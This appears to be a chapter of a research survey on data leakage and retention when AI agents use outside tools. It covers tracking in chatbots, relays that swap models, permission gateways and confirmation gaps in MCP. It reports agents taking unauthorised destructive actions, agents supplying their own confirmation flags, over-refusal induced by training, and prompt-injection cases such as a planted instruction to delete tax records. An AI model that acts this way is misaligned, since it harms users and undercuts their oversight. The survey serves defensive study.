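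Researchers identified 44 outside organisations, and every chatbot used at least one advertising or tracking service. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps passed on conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots, often with an identifier that could link the data to a particular person.

A chat's title can reveal sensitive information, such as a diagnosis, because the chatbot writes it as a summary of the conversation. *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that three websites sent chat titles to nine outside companies in total, including Meta and TikTok. When a user shared a Grok conversation, Meta and TikTok received prompts and screenshots. Refusing cookies helped at some of the nine services, but trackers at four kept collecting data.

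In *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues tested 42 chatbots, including some for legal and health questions. They found that 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact prompts. They opened two conversations on each general-purpose chatbot and switched between them, because a title appears only after the first prompt. A test that sends only one prompt, like the one by Jazlan and colleagues, can miss titles being sent to trackers.

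Bekos and colleagues also used a modified browser that logged which parts of a page each script read. The tracking scripts read the page title, as they would on a news site, but on the chatbot pages the title summarised a private conversation. A chatbot's developers could therefore leak titles without meaning to. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked conversation data, 11 also sent the user's email address to trackers.

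Traffic capture shows that data went to a tracker, but not whether the tracker kept it. The IMDEA researchers got closer to detecting retention by putting marked links in Grok conversations. Cornelißen reports that the links received 70 visits over the following hours and days, from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries. Somebody had found or kept the links, but the visits alone don't show whether it was xAI, a tracker or a stranger, because anyone with a conversation's web address could read it unless the user changed a setting.

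Both studies looked at consumer products, and Oliveira and colleagues excluded enterprise plans. An agent that calls the converter's API doesn't load a web page, so scripts like these wouldn't run. The converter could still send the same details from its own servers, as Grok does when it passes conversation addresses and titles to Meta and TikTok.

### Relays that may serve another model

A firm may reach its model provider through a relay, a company that resells access to other companies' models. The relay can read every prompt it passes on. It can also save money by sending prompts to a cheap model while charging for an expensive one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such swaps.

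The test uses questions about moderately obscure facts. Most models agree on easy questions, and a single model gives varying answers to very hard ones. Some questions in between get the same answer from one model every time, sometimes a wrong one, while other models often answer differently. The researchers collect the official model's answers to these questions, then ask it again to measure how often it contradicts itself. They then ask the relay the same questions and flag it if its answers differ from the official model's significantly more often than the official model's own variation could explain.

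The test for Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 224 questions, and the official model gave inconsistent answers to 1.3% of them. Allowing for sampling error, its true inconsistency rate could be as high as about 4.4%. One relay differed from the stored answers on 5.4% of questions and passed, because that is not significantly above 4.4%. Another differed on 13.4% and failed.

In controlled trials, KBF detected all 155 swaps to a model in the same or a lower price class and raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model. Fang and colleagues then tested 28 endpoints on six real platforms, counting each model on each platform as one endpoint. They flagged seven, six of which were supposed to be Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold. At the test's 5% significance level, 28 endpoints serving the genuine models should produce no more than one or two flags, so chance probably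 doesn't explain all seven.

A flag shows that the answers are inconsistent with the official model, but the researchers stress that finding the cause takes other evidence. Price differences offer a hint about the cause. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and KBF flagged the cheaper version on five platforms and the more expensive version on one. This pattern is consistent with deliberate swapping, though a relay might also run its cheaper version with different settings.

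KBF can miss a relay that swaps models for only a few requests. With two rounds of questions, it reached a 95% detection rate once the relay diverted 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models. A relay that recognises the test questions could also send just those to the genuine model.

None of this measures retention, since a relay can serve the right model and still keep every prompt. Finding the wrong model gives a customer reason to doubt the relay's honesty and put less weight on its retention promise, but it doesn't show whether the relay kept the prompts or where they are. The relay may also have sent the firm's contract to a provider with which the firm has no agreement.

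### Permissions that can only narrow

Finding hidden links after the fact is slow, so some researchers want limits to travel with the task. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a system called the Agentic Principal Chain, in which each agent passes on no more authority than it has. A permission has four parts: the resources an agent may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*), and combinations of actions that are forbidden (*X*). When one agent hands work to another, a trusted gateway combines the first agent's permission with the limits for the second agent's role:

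(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

Suppose the firm's main agent is allowed to read the supply contract and the client's billing file, convert documents, and send email. It hands the conversion to a second agent, whose role allows it to read contracts and convert documents. The second agent can then read and convert the supply contract, but it can't open the billing file or send email. Any combination of actions forbidden to the main agent, such as reading a confidential file and then writing to an outsider, is also forbidden to the second agent.

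Muruaga proves two results. The first concerns an agent's "blast radius", meaning the resources it could affect within a damage budget that the whole chain shares. If BR(*i*) is the blast radius after *i* handovers, then

BR(*i*) ⊆ BR(*i* − 1)

Each handover can only remove resources, and what earlier agents have spent still counts against the budget. An attacker who takes over the fourth agent can therefore reach no more than the third agent could.

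The second result is that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome, such as sending a confidential document outside the firm. This holds only if every forbidden outcome requires at least two types of action and the firm has listed two of the required types for each outcome. The gateway must also check actions one at a time, and the list can't change during a session.

The system's protection against data theft depends heavily on the list being complete. With a complete list, it blocked all 544 data theft cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents. After Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of those cases succeeded. Even with the complete list, 60.4% of attacks that did direct harm succeeded, because each needed only one permitted action.

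Muruaga also tested the system on AgentDojo, inserting a malicious call after the agent's first legitimate one to simulate an attacker who controlled the model. Between 75% and 100% of data-theft attempts succeeded without the system, depending on the setting, and none succeeded with it. Agents using the system completed fewer legitimate tasks. The drop was 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions and 13.9 when the gateway refused them. In 99 further scenarios with chains of two to eight handovers, the gateway made the expected decision every time. All of these tests are synthetic. An attacker who reads a file in one session and sends it in another gets past the gateway.

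These limits constrain even a hijacked agent, as long as all its calls go through the gateway. The OCR company's calls don't go through the firm's gateway, and once the converter has the contract, it can send a copy from its own servers without using the gateway either. A narrow permission would still stop the OCR company from fetching other files from the firm's document store, even if the company is dishonest. But the OCR company needs the same pages as the converter, so narrowing its permission doesn't reduce what it learns from them. This is consistent with the first theorem, which rules out a larger blast radius but not an unchanged one.

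### Signed handovers and named recipients

Another proposal is to keep a signed record of each handover. An extension of OAuth can list the parties that have acted for a user, but Muruaga points out that listing them doesn't limit their authority. His gateway writes a record before each action and doesn't act if it can't write one. Each record contains a hash of the one before, so changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the sequence. Somebody could still delete the latest entries unnoticed unless the gateway regularly publishes the newest hash or uses storage that only allows additions.

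Signatures can't reveal a transfer that nobody recorded. If the converter logs its transfer to the OCR company but not the one to the analytics firm, every signature will be valid, but the recipient count will be one too low. Signed records therefore help honest companies trace mistakes, but they bind only companies that choose to write them.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found no deployed standard for checking permissions across several handovers, although OAuth works well for a single one. It also cites a figure of 45.6% for the share of organisations that run agents on shared API keys. When agents share a key, a record may show which company made a call but not which of its agents made it.

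Attestation could give stronger evidence if each report also identified the next recipient. The converter's approved program would contain the expected measurement of the OCR program, and would check the OCR machine against it before encrypting the page images for that machine. The law firm would check the converter's report and read both programs. The converter's operator couldn't redirect the images without changing the converter program's measurement. Google's Private AI Compute already has machines attest to each other, though one company runs them all. Ding and colleagues' capability leases also list permitted recipients, but a dishonest provider could ignore them.

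With sound hardware and properly reviewed code, attestation would work even against an operator that wanted to cheat, but every company in the chain would have to take part. If the OCR company offered no attestation, the converter's program would have to refuse to send it the page images, and the converter would need to recognise the text itself.

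## Whether the model or the software around it should do the checking

An approved list of subcontractors protects the contract only if something checks the list before the agent sends the file. The law firm could leave this check to the model by putting its retention rules in the prompt. The firm could also program the rules into the host, which can block any call.

### The case for the model

The model has read the lawyer's question, so it can work out that finding the termination clauses doesn't require the client's billing file. It can read a retention policy written in ordinary English and compare it with the firm's instructions. If a converter's schema has a field for the client's date of birth, the model can notice that this is odd and ask the lawyer before filling it in. A programmer would have to foresee each of these cases to write a rule for it.

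Fixed rules are especially weak when the request is unclear. If a user says "pay the bill" and there are several invoices, someone has to ask which one. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) excludes such requests from the scope of its host-side defence.

### The case for the host

A rule in the host applies the same way to every call, and no prompt can change it, but a model is open to prompt injection. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in an unprotected agent's tool results. In tasks with four tool calls, instructions in the first result succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the second. The planted text stays in the model's context, so an early attack gets more chances to work.

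Wen and colleagues had separate worker agents read the tool results, and only values in a fixed format could reach the main agent. When this isolation was the only defence, 2.19% of attacks succeeded.

*ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) compares the two approaches on 120 simulated travel, shopping and healthcare tasks. One group of agents had a privacy instruction. Another group had a program between the agent and its tools that examined each value in a call. The program checks where the value came from, whether the task needs it and whether this recipient should have it, then sends the value, asks the user or removes it. For example, a hotel booking can include the dates the user typed, but not a home address that the agent silently copied from the user's profile.

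The table gives averages for four models. "Improper disclosure" is the rate at which agents sent data without asking when they should have asked or withheld it.

| Protection | Improper disclosure, standard tasks | Improper disclosure, high-risk tasks | Tasks completed, standard | Tasks completed, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 76% | 97% | 97% |
| Privacy instruction to the model | 4% | 4% | 75% | 69% |
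| Program outside the model | 9% | 6% | 97% | 97% |

The instruction prevented slightly more disclosures than the program, but agents given the instruction failed many more tasks. Instructions also don't always work this well. In Li and Xu's comparison, the best prompt-based method reduced privacy exposure by only 33.2%.

The program asked the user to approve about one in five values. Its 97% completion rate depends on the user approving all of them, and it fell to 93% when the simulated user refused them all. Fu and Fu didn't test real users, who may misread a question or get tired of answering.

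### What each can observe

The host and the model have different information about a call, but neither can look at the operator's disks.

| Information | Model | Host |
|---|---|---|
| What the lawyer wants to find out | Yes, from the conversation | Only as far as someone has written rules for it |
| The tool's description and reply | Yes | Yes |
| What leaves the firm's network | Only the arguments it wrote | Yes, if all traffic passes through a proxy that can decrypt it |
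| Files that a local tool leaves behind | Only if it looks for them | Yes, by comparing the sandbox before and after |
| The terms the firm has signed | Only if someone puts them in the prompt | Only if someone turns them into a list of approved tools |
| Copies on the operator's servers | No | No |

Adding a second model to check the first doesn't help much if both read the same reply. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested this with 40 pairs of tool results. In each pair, one result included disclosures that the other left out. Without the disclosures, agents claimed more than the evidence supported, and the models checking their answers often approved them. Most of these verdicts changed once the checkers had the missing information. A converter's reply that omits storage details could mislead an agent and its reviewer in the same way.

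Host software can instead compare a tool's answers with those of a trusted copy. In a test of this method, *ProbeID* (2026) found that a tool altered after approval put wrong values into 15 of 16 tasks. Probing the tools first reduced this to nine tasks but led to 102 refused calls. The remaining errors came from two tools that answered every probe correctly. A converter that returns the right text but keeps a copy of the contract would also pass.

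### Testing agents' care with tools

ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues released in 2023, was an early test of how agents behave when their tools could do damage. A language model simulates each tool's replies, so an agent can attempt a risky bank transfer without moving any money. Researchers can test dangerous situations this way with little effort, but the results depend on how well the model imitates real tools.

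More recent tests simulate services in ordinary code and compare their state before and after the agent's calls. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent changed something the user hadn't authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Many of these runs would pass a test that only checks whether the task was completed, because the agent also did what the user wanted.

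Forty-five of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous. For example, the user asked the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" when two emails had that subject. The models had instructions to ask a question in such cases instead of guessing, but they acted without asking 38.8% of the time. Newer models may ask more often.

Benchmarks can also discourage models from asking before they act. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use. In its basic category, 322 of the 734 reference turns involve a destructive action, such as deleting a file or sending a message, taken without asking first. A model that stops to ask fails the turn because the scripted user never answers.

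Kovalenko and Redchych added a user who answers the models' questions. Claude Haiku 5.5's average score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, mainly because it could now get clarification. The models hardly ever asked for permission. A destructive action was required in 712 conversations, and no model completed more than six of these with every such action confirmed.

In a separate condition, the researchers labelled each function with MCP's annotation terms but didn't tell the models to use the labels. The labels made no measurable difference to any of the eight models they tested, seven of which were open models with at most 8 billion parameters.

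None of these experiments tests whether an agent notices that a tool retains data. They score only what the agent changes or discloses, so an agent would lose no points for choosing a converter that keeps every contract forever over one that deletes them.

### Teaching a model to check

Developers could build that missing test and use it for training. They would write simulated converters that all return the correct text, but some would also save a copy. They would know which ones did because they wrote the code. Some copies would leave a clue, such as a document list that the agent could request, while others would leave none.

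The agent could earn rewards for completing the task, testing a converter with a harmless file, withholding confidential details and reporting any storage it found. A small penalty for each question or test would discourage it from checking everything.

Hidden storage that leaves no clue makes the reward harder to design. Suppose 30% of the converters that look identical keep a copy. If developers punish the agent whenever it uses one of these, it may learn to avoid all converters. If they reward every correct accusation and ignore false ones, it will learn to accuse them all. They could instead ask the agent for the probability *p* that a converter keeps the file and penalise the squared error. The expected penalty is then

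0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*²

This is smallest when *p* = 0.3, so the agent does best by reporting its actual uncertainty. But it would have learned the 30% from the simulation, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for real converters.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tried a related form of training in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. They built a simulated office in which every tool declares its effects, and fine-tuned small open models on examples of good behaviour, including asking before doing anything irreversible. The tools had no hidden storage. In 498 office tasks, Qwen3-4B took 94 destructive actions without confirmation before training and none afterwards.

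The habit of asking for confirmation didn't transfer well to new tools. In a simulated online shop that the model had never seen, the original Qwen3-4B made 7 unconfirmed payments, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks. The main fine-tuned version made 24, and versions trained on other data mixes made between 19 and 64. The researchers think the models had learned to ask before using particular tools, without learning the general rule. The version that made 19 was shown each tool's effects and given varied tool names during training. Larger models might generalise better, but this experiment is a good reason to test on unfamiliar tools.

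Training can also cause needless refusals. One public mix of training data contained many replies like "I don't have access to a tool for that". After training on it, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on one group of leaderboard tests fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. Removing those examples brought it back to 84.8%. In another experiment, Kovalenko and Redchych taught Falcon3-3B to decline when it lacked the right tool. In the shop, its tool calls per task fell from 6.20 to 0.01, which is why it committed no safety violations there.

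An agent might also learn to run a check and ignore the result, especially if developers reward the check itself. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a benchmark in which tools return plausible but wrong data, therefore scores checking separately from whether the agent adopts the wrong answer. Retention training could similarly reward a test of the converter only if the agent holds back the contract after finding a stored copy.

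### When neither the server nor the host asks

Even a well-trained model needs a person it can ask. MCP recommends letting a person refuse a tool call, but it doesn't specify which program should ask them. The host can show a prompt before it sends the call. The server can also send the person a question through the host, but only if the host supports this feature, which is called elicitation.

In a November study, *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined both sides. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry and looked for destructive tools, those that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They sorted these tools by what the server does in its default configuration.

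| Tier | Server's default behaviour | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | No confirmation and no destructive label | 70% |
| T1 | A destructive label, but no confirmation | 20% |
| T2 | The model can supply the confirmation itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host allows it, otherwise goes ahead | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has approved | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools therefore have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The split between the first two tiers is much less certain.

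Of 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits, 32 had no approval step by default, including all 16 development kits. Seven asked for approval before ordinary calls. One used the tool's annotations to decide, and another used a language model.

Yao and colleagues then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 hosts that were finished applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, nothing required a person's approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered this to 47.5%. These figures give each host equal weight, so they don't show how often real users face an unapproved deletion.

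Servers and clients sometimes rely on each other to get the user's confirmation. The developers of one mapping server turned off its confirmation step by default because they expected MCP clients to handle it. Some servers that do request confirmation will proceed without it if the host can't pass the request to the user.

The researchers also tested what a model does when nobody asks it to check. A user told an agent to delete one old note, but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete the user's tax records as well. Four inexpensive models deleted the tax records in 479 of 960 runs. A fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did in 240 runs. Some models can therefore resist this attack, but a firm would have to test its own model to find out whether it does.

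In some runs, the server required the model to set `confirm=true` before deleting anything. Even when the planted text didn't mention this setting, the models set it and completed 127 of 169 attempted deletions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash often set it on its first call for the deletion the user had requested, without asking the user. The setting therefore doesn't show whether a person agreed to the deletion.

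The researchers' definition, like MCP's destructive label, leaves out keeping a copy, so even if confirmation were universal, nobody would have to ask the lawyer before the converter stored the contract.

### Checks in a team of agents

A firm that divides work among several agents can end up with none of them checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data they had made it impossible to do both, so they had to choose which goal to favour.

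The teams' software missed more sepsis patients than the single agents' software did. The gap in the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with two other recent models, and 1 to 5 with two less capable ones. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A firm can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that one good test result will carry over to other work.

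Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record what the agents did. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis software, discover that it harmed patients, and try to fix it. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This explanation worked less well for the news task.

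Most remedies were unreliable, including group chats and having agents review each other's work. On the sepsis task, telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap. The best remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the work, and have the manager write a safety requirements document. Together these raised the average sepsis score 32 points above an ordinary team's. The safety lead alone raised it by 26 points, though less consistently across models.

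The experiments used only Claude models and didn't involve checking outside tools, but the same thing could easily happen with the law firm's contract. The main agent might assume that the agent handling the conversion had read the converter's terms, while that agent assumed that the main agent wouldn't have chosen an unapproved converter. Telling both to "be careful about retention" could leave the check undone. The firm should assign the check to one agent, give that agent the list of acceptable terms, and let it stop any call.

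### Dividing the work

The host is better at enforcing limits the firm can state in advance, and the model is better at noticing when those limits don't suit a particular task. For the supply contract, the host could allow uploads only to converters the firm has approved. If the file unexpectedly contained someone's medical records, the model could warn the lawyer, who would then decide whether to send it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes similar software, in which the model proposes an action and the host decides whether to authorise it, but the paper claims no formal guarantee of safety.

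Experiments best support the host's part of this arrangement. Fu and Fu's program prevented most improper disclosures without the large drop in completed tasks that the instruction caused, and Wen and colleagues' isolation stopped most attacks. Sequeira and Iqbal's system compares each call with patterns from earlier legitimate runs, then checks sensitive values against a list, and sends only the unclear cases to a model. It blocked 94.3% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it also stopped 4.9% of legitimate runs. A system trained on past runs would also treat a converter that had always kept contracts as normal.

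Models often guessed in ambiguous tasks, so there is less evidence that the model will raise doubts when it should. The firm therefore shouldn't rely on a warning from the model to stop a transfer that a fixed rule could block. It is also unclear how much the person contributes, because Yao and colleagues checked whether a host required approval but not whether users read the request before approving it.

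If hosts asked for approval of every tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the share of application–tool pairs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But tools that the researchers had flagged as possibly destructive and then found harmless would also trigger prompts in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%.

The firm can estimate when a prompt is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that a call is a mistake, *d* the chance that the lawyer would notice, *L* the loss from the mistake and *c* the cost of interrupting the lawyer. The host should ask when

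*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose there is a 2% chance that sending the contract to a new converter is a mistake, which would cost $50,000, and the lawyer would catch half of such mistakes. Asking the lawyer is then worth $500, far more than a minute of the lawyer's time. With the same probabilities, asking about a public steel-price lookup with a possible loss of $10 is worth 10 cents. People also tend to stop reading frequent prompts, which lowers *d*, the chance that the lawyer catches a mistake.

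Automatic checks such as ToolMinimize and Omega's rules add only milliseconds, but asking a person takes much longer. If an agent makes 20 calls and the lawyer spends 15 seconds on each prompt, the task takes five extra minutes. If the lawyer has gone home, the task may wait until morning. Asking only about new recipients or unusual data would usually mean one prompt or none. The firm can also decide in advance what the host should do if nobody answers. For a confidential contract, the host could refuse the upload and try the firm's own conversion software.
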